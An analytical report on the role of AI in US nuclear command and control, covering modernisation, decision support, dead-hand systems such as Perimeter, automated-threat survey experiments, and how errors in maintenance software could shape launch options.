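The testing covers equipment and people together. Where feasible, every test flight of a nuclear delivery system begins with an exercise message that crews must decode and authenticate as they would a real one. The Air Force runs simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. STRATCOM also grades the radio link between its airborne launch control aircraft and the missile silos over the previous 12 months, though the scores are secret. It rates 99 per cent connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

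Hayes points out a gap in how STRATCOM uses these figures. Planners estimate the chance that a weapon reaches its target by multiplying four probabilities:

P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(gets through defences) × P(does not hit terrain on the way)

The formula omits the performance of crews and communications. With invented values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, it gives a chance of arrival of about 80 per cent. If crews received and carried out only 97 per cent of valid orders, the true figure would be about 78 per cent. Hayes fears that such omissions could make commanders, and especially a president, too confident that a strike would go to plan. The error is small when crews are nearly perfect, as they may well be in drills, but it could be much larger in a war, with links broken and some crews dead.

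The measure also counts only valid orders, so a crew that obeyed every message, genuine or forged, could score perfectly. STRATCOM may test the rejection of false orders elsewhere. However, a service that judged a new decoding aid by this score alone would learn whether crews had become faster and more reliable at launching, but not whether they had become worse at rejecting false orders.

Fixed procedures also make AI harder to introduce because years of drill results come from crews who do the decoding and checking themselves. If a program took over part of that work, those results would apply to a procedure no longer in use, and the services would have to build a new record. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute notes that the 2020 framework has no measure for the reliability of AI algorithms, and that any newer methods for assessing it are not public.

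The two-person rule, however, is a deliberate policy rather than a technical barrier. Nobody decided in 1976 to exclude machine learning from SACCS, but the military did decide to require two people, and it can keep requiring them after replacing every old computer. Such procedures are part of how states satisfy the always/never rule.

### Modernisation in 2026

The United States is now replacing much of the hardware. The $154 billion budget estimate for 2025 to 2034 comes to about $15 billion a year. Hays cites one contract worth $13 billion for new airborne command posts and another worth $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of a new communications network. The table combines the timetables from Hays and from Cortino and Murphy.

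| Present system | Replacement | Timetable as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| E-6B aircraft, which relay orders to submarines | E-130J | Late 2020s |
| E-4B airborne command posts | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |
| Infrared warning satellites | Four new satellites, and two more to watch the polar region | First launch delayed to 2026; polar launch in 2028 |
| Protected communications satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom | By the 2030s |
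| Minuteman III missiles | Sentinel missiles | From 2029 |

Missile launch equipment has to work with NC3, although missiles are not part of NC3 in the narrow sense. The Sentinel missile programme has had to be restructured, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center announced in February 2026 that the restructuring would finish that year. Cortino and Murphy report that the modernisation programmes are at different stages, over budget and behind schedule. They blame unclear and divided responsibilities among the services, a problem that eased somewhat after the head of STRATCOM took charge of the whole enterprise in 2018. Hays thinks too many responsibilities are still split. He singles out the upgrade to the sensors that detect nuclear explosions as one that has fallen behind.

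Part of the delay is deliberate. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Chris Adams, a manager at the defence company Northrop Grumman, compares replacing old equipment to swinging along playground rings, where a child grabs the next ring before letting go of the last. Old and new equipment have to run side by side until the new equipment is proven to work. During that time engineers must connect the two, and Hays expects cyber risks to rise at such connections.

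New hardware supplies much of what a learned model needs. Digital sensors produce records, modern computers can run larger programs, and Hays writes that designers intend the new communications satellites to accommodate AI later. General Thomas Bussiere, as head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that a digital backbone makes further upgrades possible, although cyberattack was probably his largest concern. The connections that would let engineers update a model every month would also give an attacker more opportunities to reach it.

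### Whether AI followed the new hardware

Old equipment does not appear to be the main obstacle. If it were, machine learning should have appeared soon after engineers replaced it, but the public record gives little sign of that in critical work. Engineers have fitted several American early-warning radars with advanced digital signal processing, yet the Federation of American Scientists workshop in 2025 still described the country's warning software as rule-based. Hays describes the use of AI to combine data from many radars and satellites as a future development, and says that operators now rely on carefully managed data links and handovers.

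SACCS is a similar, smaller case. Its hardware was decades old in 2019, but young Air Force programmers were constantly updating its software, according to Insinna. They rewrote old code to make it easier to maintain and worked on the screens that missile crews use. The Air Force could therefore change the software on one of its oldest systems, but nothing in the report suggests that it added machine learning.

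If old hardware kept AI out, China should have found it easier to put AI into early warning, because its command system has less old hardware than the American one. Yet McDonnell and colleagues put the chance that China was developing such AI in 2022 at only about even. This is weak evidence because China is secretive, and a country with poor warning sensors would have had little data to train on. Still, the estimate does not support the idea that newer equipment leads quickly to AI.

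Old hardware does not always keep AI out of support work. The drones that inspect the ageing B-52H carry their own cameras, and analysts can run the software on ordinary computers, so nobody has to connect anything to the bomber's nuclear equipment or recertify that equipment. A program that advised a commander during an attack, however, would need live data from the warning network.

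## The view that AI should do more

The officers who run American nuclear forces want AI to do more than maintenance and logistics. They want it to sort sensor data, report the condition of the forces, prepare options for the president and choose communication paths for his orders, with a person still making every decision to use nuclear weapons. Two American writers on deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, go much further and propose an automated system for retaliation. Both proposals respond to a shortage of time, but only the automated system would take the decision away from a person, so a good argument for decision aids does not support automated retaliation.

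### What American commanders want

*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), from the defence news site TWZ, collects several remarks General Cotton of STRATCOM made about his plans in 2024. In October he said that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In November he said that if a president asked him how to carry out an idea, he would much rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to speed up work on surveillance data, much of which staff never use, and to tell him the status of his forces.

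Much of the work of preparing a new strike option is searching and arithmetic, which software does quickly if its data are current. If all the ready-made war plans are larger than the situation calls for, a tailored option might allow a smaller strike even when the president has only ten minutes to decide. An up-to-date status report might also keep the president from choosing a plan that relies on bombers that cannot fly.

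However, speed is most valuable when there is least time to check the result. If a crisis allows two hours for planning, officers can examine the software's proposals, but the president gains little from having them sooner. During a missile attack, the software might be the only way to get a tailored option, and nobody would have time to check it for mistakes.

Software that produces options faster may also shorten deliberation. While planners work for two hours, other advisers can question the aim, a lawyer can object to a target and new reports can arrive. A president who receives three finished options after two minutes may feel that he should pick one. He could still wait, and a disciplined staff could remind him that he can, but nothing in the software encourages him to.

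Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, rate AI for decision support and communications as relatively low risk and probably stabilising, though they want more technical research first. The Federation of American Scientists workshop put decision support among the higher-risk uses. They may disagree partly because "decision support" is a broad term. It covers both listing which missiles are ready, where an officer can confirm the answer by calling the base, and recommending targets, where there is no right answer to check against. Cotton's request for better status reports is therefore easier to defend than his request for faster options.

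Cotton rejects letting a machine decide. He said in November that STRATCOM has no equivalent of the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and never will.

### Choosing a path for an order

In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, described how AI might also find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the crew that would fire. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions, and a human operator would not be able to tell which links an enemy had compromised.

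The calculation resembles the one for a supply route, with the chance that each link works in place of its travel time. Suppose that an order can go by satellite over two links, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, or by radio over three links with chances of 98, 97 and 95 per cent. If the links fail independently, the chance that a whole path works is the product of the chances of its links:

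- Satellite: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81
- Radio: 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.90

The radio path is better even though it has more links. On a large network, the software can replace each chance *p* with −log *p*, which turns the products into sums, and then use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total.

Before the path is chosen, machine learning could estimate the chance that an enemy has jammed or broken into each link by studying the traffic on it. The path would be only as reliable as those estimates, and a competent intruder would try to make a compromised link look normal.

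A simpler protection is to send the order by every path at once. If the two paths fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.19 × 0.10), or about 98 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the better path alone. Choosing a path matters more when capacity is scarce or when the sender wants to avoid a link that an enemy may be monitoring. A program that ranks the links while the old ones keep carrying the order can do little harm, unlike one that can shut links down.

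McDonnell and colleagues describe a more persuasive use of such software. If an enemy disabled some communications or warning satellites, a program could quickly find and connect to military, commercial or allied replacements. Leaders who trusted the network to survive would have less reason to act before they lost it.

Neuman insisted on a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data were exactly right, because corrupted data could produce a wrong output that nobody would notice. But he had also said that an operator could not judge which path was secure. The operator could therefore confirm the wording of an order but would have to trust that the route was secure.

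### Whether leaders would gain time

The best argument that AI could reduce nuclear risk is that it could give leaders longer to think. McDonnell and colleagues call this "decision time expansion". Software might detect an attack sooner, assess it better and pass orders to crews faster. They say crews need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order after receiving it, so any time saved there could give the president longer to decide.

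The table shows the effect with invented times, in minutes, for a president who wants the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land.

| | Today | With faster software |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 8 | 5 |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 12 | 7 |
| Left for the president if the missiles take 30 minutes | 10 | 18 |
| Left for the president if the missiles take 15 minutes | None | 3 |

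If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the software gives the president eight more minutes to decide. When the flight takes only 15 minutes, he could previously have retaliated only after impact. The software makes it possible to fire before impact, so an adviser could now urge him to decide within three minutes. The same improvement can therefore give a leader more time in one attack and put him at risk of a rushed decision in another.

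McDonnell and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, "decision time compression". They expect the United States, Russia and China all to seek faster decisions, and each country's gain in speed would leave the others with less time. A leader who believed that an enemy could disarm him within minutes might order a nuclear response to an attack on one base before learning whether the attack went further. They do not estimate which effect would be larger. Competition makes compression a serious possibility, because a government that gains time for its own leader cannot control how an enemy uses similar gains.

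The argument that AI could give leaders more time is stronger for warning that comes long before a launch. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after an American aircraft photographed Soviet forces on the island. Software that found the missiles in the photographs sooner could have given President Kennedy another day.

The Cuban missile crisis also shows the value of deciding slowly. McDonnell and colleagues write that most of Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that would have led to nuclear war, and that the main exception was Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. They suggest training option-generating software to favour de-escalation, in case no adviser like Stevenson is present. That might help, but staff who knew about the preference could discount the advice. An ordinary language model would not favour de-escalation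 by default, since no model in Payne's games ever chose to concede.

Early warning can also be wrong, and a warning program can spread an unfounded fear while making it look like the result of a calculation. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that Soviet officials gave the program selected data that tended to confirm their existing view of American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

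McDonnell and colleagues also propose some uses that have little to do with speed. Software could look for faulty or compromised parts in the supply chain, model what happens to a warhead in a lightning strike or a vehicle crash, and flag unusual activity around storage sites. These uses could make accidents and theft less likely without affecting how a leader decides, and engineers would usually have time to check the results. They are the safest uses in the case for more AI, although a faulty program controlling access to a storage site could let the wrong person in.

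### Survivable forces and the value of waiting

A leader feels pressure to fire on warning mainly because he fears he will be unable to retaliate later. If his forces are likely to survive an attack, he can wait.

Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real and *s* the chance that the country could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. *R* is the value the leader puts on being able to retaliate, and *W* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If he waits and the attack is real, his expected loss is (1 − *s*)*R*. If he fires and the warning is false, he causes *W*. Firing at once looks better to him only if

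*p*(1 − *s*)*R* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which means *p* > *W* / (*W* + (1 − *s*)*R*).

Suppose he gives *R* and *W* the same value. If his forces have a 20 per cent chance of surviving, he would fire once he was more than 56 per cent sure that the attack was real. If they have a 95 per cent chance, he would have to be more than 95 per cent sure. Most people would say that starting a nuclear war by mistake is far worse than failing to retaliate, which raises both thresholds.

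Missile submarines make *s* large because an enemy has to find them before it can destroy them, so the United States needs speed much less than the ten-minute deadline suggests. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend stronger second-strike forces, which can retaliate after an attack, as the surest protection against automated threats. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. It also proposes that the major nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation.

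Supporters of faster systems can answer that submarines may not stay hidden. The Washington Times (2024) cites testimony to a congressional commission on China that AI could process large amounts of sensor data to track submarines at sea and mobile missiles on land, especially when combined with quantum sensors. If that worked, *s* would fall and the pressure to fire early would return. But this is a forecast, and navies could respond with quieter submarines, decoys or new patrol areas.

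A submarine crew that survives an attack still needs a valid order, and an enemy might kill everyone entitled to give one. The Soviet Union built its dead-hand system, Perimetr, to deal with this danger.

### How Perimeter worked

Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as a semi-autonomous system that works in stages:

1. Someone turns the system on.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
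3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

In this account, a person still decides whether to launch, and the machine determines who that person is. The Washington Times gives a different account, in which Perimeter can launch missiles automatically through commands already sent to their silos. Both accounts may be true of different settings or periods, but outsiders cannot tell. The newspaper also says the system is thought to still be in use.

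The argument that Perimeter encouraged restraint follows from the model. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could turn the system on and wait, knowing that nothing would happen if the warning was false and that somebody could still retaliate if it was real and he died. Perimeter would have raised *s* and so removed a reason to fire early. This could work even if the enemy did not know the system existed, because the Soviet leader was the one who needed reassurance, but a secret system could not deter an attack.

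This is a reasonable deduction, but there is no well-documented crisis in which a Soviet leader held back because Perimeter was on. It also depends on what happens in the bunker, where the officer would know that the sensors had reported an explosion and that nobody in the capital was answering. A single accidental explosion near the capital could produce both signs by setting off the sensors and cutting the link. The officer could refuse to launch, but he would have no superior to ask and little new information.

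A fully automatic version would remove even the officer's chance to refuse. Any dead hand raises *s*, but unlike submarines, it also adds a new way for a war to start by mistake.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to respond to an attack. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the American command system before the president could give an order. If an automated system made retaliation certain whatever happened to the president, the enemy would gain nothing from such an attack.

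The danger they describe is real. Deterrence weakens if an enemy believes that killing a few dozen people would stop retaliation, and more submarines would not change that belief. Their remedy has the merit of addressing the command system, the part of the force that a surprise attack on the leadership would target.

But shorter warning does not by itself favour an automated reply. A stealthy cruise missile may give no warning, and a program that relies on the same sensors would miss it too. A system that waits for explosions, as Perimeter does, avoids this problem, but it needs a way for authority and orders to survive the attack rather than great speed.

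The United States has relied on human substitutes for the president before. Schwartz and Horowitz write that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in various circumstances. Delegation gives more people the chance to misuse that authority, but each of them can still judge what has happened and decide against a launch. McDonnell and colleagues show how automating this process could go wrong. In their example, one AI system passes launch authority to the highest-ranking survivor it can reach, and another automatically distributes launch orders. A fault in the first could lead to unauthorised nuclear use, with little time for anyone to stop the order.

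An enemy could also try to break into an automated system or feed it false data. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command chose to do so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The games concerned nuclear command in general, and the players faced no real danger. But the results suggest that a weakness in command software can tempt an opponent to attack, whereas a dead hand is meant to deter attacks.

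Hruby and Miller call automated retaliation highly risky and say that states should avoid it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reads the defence act for fiscal year 2025 as calling for a human in the loop, which would also conflict with automated retaliation. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. The United States already has submarines, airborne command posts and a practice of delegation, so an automated system would add less protection there than in a country that lacked them.

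### Whether automated threats coerce

A state could also automate its nuclear forces to frighten others into giving way. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed enemy are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out invites destruction in return. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly force an opponent to back down.

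The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments. They described the experiments in a 2025 preprint and published the study in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin was still in power and Russia was invading Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatened to respond immediately with at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. Some versions of this threat left the decision to Putin, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence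 had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 800 members of the British public in September 2023, to about 1,060 more in February 2024, and to 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that Putin controlled.

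| | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

For the second public survey, the researchers removed a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report a gain in believability of over 13 points among the public.

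The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely, at roughly 39 per cent, whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were more inclined to back down when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for a new technology and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also have seemed easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated launch system. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

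The effect on MPs is also modest. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, naming nuclear weapons moved MPs by 0.39 points, and automation added 0.18. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that addition. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.08, which many researchers would not count as significant. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which makes the one-sided test defensible, but the result needs repeating.

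Real automated threats would probably be less convincing than those in the survey, which told people that the system existed and was on. A real government would have to persuade its enemies of that. It would not want to publish the software, and it would have a strong reason to bluff, since a false claim would let it make the threat without giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an enemy might back down even if it thought the claim only fairly likely to be true. They expect such claims to be more believable from autocrats who distrust their own officers, or from leaders who are losing a war.

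The experiment provides little evidence about the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin propose. In the scenario, Putin makes his threat to protect a conquest, while a dead hand is meant to deter a nuclear attack on its owner's country. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is already easier to believe, so automation may add less credibility.

The imagined system reacts to missiles and aircraft, so a false radar reading could also start a nuclear war even if NATO had done nothing. Designers could add an override that lets the leader stop a mistaken launch, but an enemy who knew about it would expect him to use it, and the threat would be less credible. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not accept the risk of a mistaken launch they could not stop, and they urge NATO countries not to build such systems.

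### The fear of falling behind

Much of the urgency in the case for more AI comes from competition with Russia and China. Neuman said that if the United States did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose, and I'm not interested in losing". General Cotton told reporters in August 2024 that American forces did not allow AI to authorise nuclear operations, and that he hoped adversaries understood the danger too. The Washington Times presented the American policy as a restriction that China and Russia might not share.

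The most concrete evidence at that time concerned China. According to the newspaper, Chinese officials rejected limits on AI in nuclear forces during talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, and said that even discussing such systems would undermine deterrence. The refusal raised concern in the United States that China might be considering a system that would respond automatically if an attack killed its leaders. But six months later Xi Jinping joined Biden in endorsing human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a speaker on Lawfare's podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not withdrawn from that understanding. China's earlier refusal is therefore poor evidence that it was building an automatic system. It may have objected to American terms, or to revealing anything about its forces.

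McDonnell and colleagues quote Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a Chinese plan of 2017 called for bringing AI quickly into national defence. These general statements of ambition make it likely that both countries are exploring military AI, but they do not show that either is ahead in using AI in nuclear command. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions on human control. Without that clarity, states may assume the worst about each other.

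Even a real Russian or Chinese lead might matter less than Neuman's warning implies. If Russian staff could prepare nuclear options in two minutes and American staff needed two hours, American submarines could still retaliate the next day. The delay would be dangerous only if it let Russia destroy those submarines or cut them off from their orders. The fear of falling behind is better founded in conventional war, where faster targeting can win battles and the losing country might turn to nuclear threats. It is also better founded for a state with a small arsenal and no secure submarines.

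The fear of falling behind a rival can do harm even when it is mistaken. A government that cannot see how well a rival's software works may wrongly believe it is behind. McDonnell and colleagues expect that a state that believed it was behind might prepare its forces to use nuclear weapons early, leaving local commanders little choice if an attack came. For the United States, protecting its submarines and its links to them would reduce that fear more directly than matching a rival's speed.

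## Whether support work can be kept apart from the launch decision

People who want AI in nuclear decision support and people who would limit it to maintenance mostly agree that using it for maintenance is safe. They assume that a mistake about a pump won't affect a launch decision. Critics reply that staffs pass the results of support work upward, so a leader may rely on a program's output without knowing that it came from a program. If that is right, restricting AI to support work reduces the danger less than it appears to.

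### How an error could travel upward

*Left of Launch*, Lindsey Sheppard's 2020 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes its title from a timeline that ends, on the right, with a launch. Sheppard placed four areas of AI far to the left: security and defence; intelligence and warning; modelling and data analysis; and logistics and maintenance. Senior decision-makers might not recognise that AI is used in these areas. A president could keep full control of the launch decision and still depend on machine learning in the logistics system.

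Shanahan, who began with maintenance as head of the Pentagon's AI centre because mistakes there did little harm, gave a similar warning in 2025. He fears that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Once several models use one another's outputs, a small error at a lower level could have a disproportionate effect at the top, and in a crisis leaders might have no time to ask how AI had shaped a recommendation. He still expects AI to be valuable, at minimal risk, in warhead design and weapon safety.

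Shanahan cites no case in which faulty support software misled a nuclear decision-maker. The nearest precedent is the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape was briefly mistaken for evidence of a nuclear attack. Under American doctrine, training is part of force management, along with maintenance and logistics, so the tape was a product of support work. No machine learning was involved, and people caught the mistake.

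Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, takes the opposite view in a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He thinks force management is perhaps where AI is most likely to be useful at low risk, because much of it resembles civilian logistics. He calls the added risks "modest or negligible compared to the status quo" and suggests that AI might prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in 2007. That August, airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which carried them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half.

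The 2007 incident supports both men's arguments. People made the mistake without AI, so a program that compared records with the weapons in storage might have helped. But an error in routine handling left commanders with false information about where six warheads were for a day and a half.

The head of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, has been more cautious than Long about routine work. He said in an interview that using AI to automate even some routine operations had not been "fully studied and worked out" (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*).

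### Four bombers that could have flown

An error in maintenance software could affect the launch decision by changing which options reach the president. Suppose a base has 20 bombers, all fit to fly, and a maintenance program wrongly flags a hydraulic pump on four of them. The base lists those four as unfit until a mechanic has looked at them, so the force-status report shows 16. Planners have three options ready for the president, but one needs 18 bombers, so they drop it and his briefing contains only two.

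| Step | Who could catch the error | What that person would need |
|---|---|---|
| The program flags four pumps | The mechanic | Time to open the pumps |
| The base lists four bombers as unfit | The maintenance supervisor | The usual number of flags, for comparison |
| The status report shows 16 | An officer at headquarters | A split count: 16 fit, 4 awaiting inspection |
| Planners drop an option | A senior planner | A list of dropped options, with reasons |
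| The president is offered two options | His military adviser | A note that a third depends on four uninspected bombers |

Only the mechanic can check the flag against the pump itself, while everyone else has to compare numbers with other numbers. Suppose the officer, the planner and the adviser would each miss one wrong count in ten. If they checked independently, all three would miss the same error only once in 1,000 times. If they all read the count from the same database, the second and third checks add little, and the chance that all three miss the error stays close to one in ten.

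The number of bombers flagged at once is a useful clue for the supervisor. If the program wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound bombers and its errors are independent, it will flag one of the 20 on average, and four or more less than 2 per cent of the time. Four at once therefore suggests a common cause, such as a faulty batch of sensors or a bad software update. Someone who knew the usual number would ask what had changed, but headquarters sees only the figure of 16 and has no reason to ask.

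A short record for each bomber would expose the error. It would give the version of the program, the reading that triggered the flag, the time, and whether a person had inspected the pump. The inspection entry matters most, and it has to stay with the count all the way up the chain of command. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. Extending that rule to maintenance programs would label the four bombers "not yet inspected".

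The error in this example does limited harm. If the dropped option was the smallest, the president must choose between two larger strikes, ask for something else or wait. But a missing bomber cannot start a war, and submarines or land-based missiles might cover the same targets. In terms of the always/never rule, the error makes a legitimate order harder to carry out but does not permit an illegitimate one.

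The opposite mistake could be worse. If the program passed four bombers with failing pumps, the report would show 20 bombers when only 16 could complete a mission, and the president might choose an option that would partly fail. Mechanics working without the program might have missed those faults too, and perhaps others that it finds. Long is therefore right to compare the program with the status quo, provided the comparison covers every step from checking the pumps to the briefing.

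The pump program does support work when a mechanic uses its flags to decide where to look, but the same code performs a critical function when its flags remove an option before anyone has checked the pump.

### Supplies, bombers and launch orders

The word "routing" is similarly used for spare parts, aircraft and messages, because the calculation is much the same, although the consequences of a mistake are very different.

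| | Supplies between bases | A bomber's flight to its target | A launch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each leg costs | Hours or fuel | Exposure to enemy defences | Risk that the link fails |
| Result of a bad route | A part arrives late | The crew dies or the strike fails | The order arrives late or not at all |
| When people would notice | Within hours, with time to send another | Perhaps only in flight | Perhaps only after the deadline |

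Long counts planning among the less risky uses of AI, including planning bomber routes, for which planners often already use modelling tools. That is reasonable for plans that officers prepare in peacetime and can examine for weeks. He is more cautious about options that planners create during a crisis, because producing them quickly could cause trouble for the people who must choose among them. He therefore wants governments to evaluate AI across all five functions of nuclear command together. In doing so, he concedes part of the critics' case, that improving one function can damage another.

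He also rates managing communication paths as the least risky use of AI in force direction. His example is software that finds new links after an attack has cut the normal ones. Without it, a message might not get through at all, so AI can do little to make things worse. The rating is less convincing for software that chooses among links that still work, because a bad choice could delay an order that would otherwise have got through, possibly even an order to stop.

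Assigning missiles to targets is a related calculation. If a missile failed at launch during a strike, a program could look for another to cover its target and work out which target that would leave uncovered. Long places this among the more dangerous uses of AI, and thinks that letting AI redesign an attack on its own in this way would be risky even with presidential authorisation. Such a program would need to know which missiles were fit to fire. In the bomber example, a false entry in the maintenance records passed through several people before it deprived the president of an option. Here, a false entry could within seconds change which targets were hit.

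Even supply routing can influence a launch decision. Suppose a program schedules six warhead convoys for the same night because they can share escorts. The plan looks efficient to the dispatcher, but a foreign analyst watching the storage site by satellite sees an unusual number of warheads leaving and may conclude that an attack is coming. That mistake would then affect the other state's launch decision through its warning system, where the dispatcher's colleagues could not correct it.

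### Equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share

A nuclear force may not know it is using AI, although the bomber example assumes it does. Many aircraft, satellites and networks also serve conventional forces, which are adopting AI faster. In January 2026, the Defense Department published a strategy to speed up adoption across the American military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) treats the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks as one of three main categories of danger, alongside NC3 itself and wider threats to strategic stability.

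Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter systems next to nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Saltini points out that an AI failure in an intelligence or conventional system, or an attack on its data, could affect nuclear command even if nuclear command itself contained no AI.

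A language model could have this effect without any technical connection. An analyst at a conventional headquarters might ask one to summarise a week of reports on an enemy air base, then copy a sentence from the summary into her own assessment. A nuclear planner who reads the assessment might take that sentence for the analyst's judgement. Shanahan warns that the output of such models may enter nuclear planning "sometimes without explicit attribution". Banning language models from every nuclear headquarters would not necessarily prevent this.

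Conventional weapons can also affect nuclear decisions directly. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that non-nuclear uses of AI may give leaders less time to decide and so make miscalculation more likely. Su and colleagues cite India's firing of BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan in May 2025. One struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

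This is poor evidence that AI caused the danger, because the same missile with older guidance would have raised the same doubt about its warhead. Ukraine's use of drones is better evidence. According to Su and colleagues, AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no rule about AI in nuclear command would have covered its drones.

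Equipment used for both nuclear and conventional missions makes any boundary harder to define. Su and colleagues suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to include every platform able to carry either type of weapon, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. A rule on maintenance software would have the same problem. If it covered only bombers assigned to nuclear missions, a bomber could receive unreviewed software during a conventional assignment and still have it when it returned to nuclear missions. If it covered the whole fleet, an air force would have to apply nuclear standards to thousands of ordinary repairs.

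### Ways to draw the line

The American, British and French pledges cover actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Su and colleagues note that states have not specified which actions those are. It is therefore unclear whether the pledges cover the bomber count. Specialists have proposed several ways to sort the uses of AI, but the bomber count shows weaknesses in each.

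The simplest way to keep support work apart from the launch decision is to sort AI uses by function. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable divided AI in nuclear forces into eight uses, with maintenance separate from planning and decision-making. That test rates the pump program as low-risk and misses the four bombers. The roundtable report tries to close this gap with "firebreaks", under which a support tool should not move towards decisions without new review, testing and authorisation. Connecting the program's flags to the status report would then count as a new use. This is a good rule, but a staff officer can get around it by copying a number from the maintenance display. A firebreak therefore has to restrict what people do with the output as well as what engineers do with the software.

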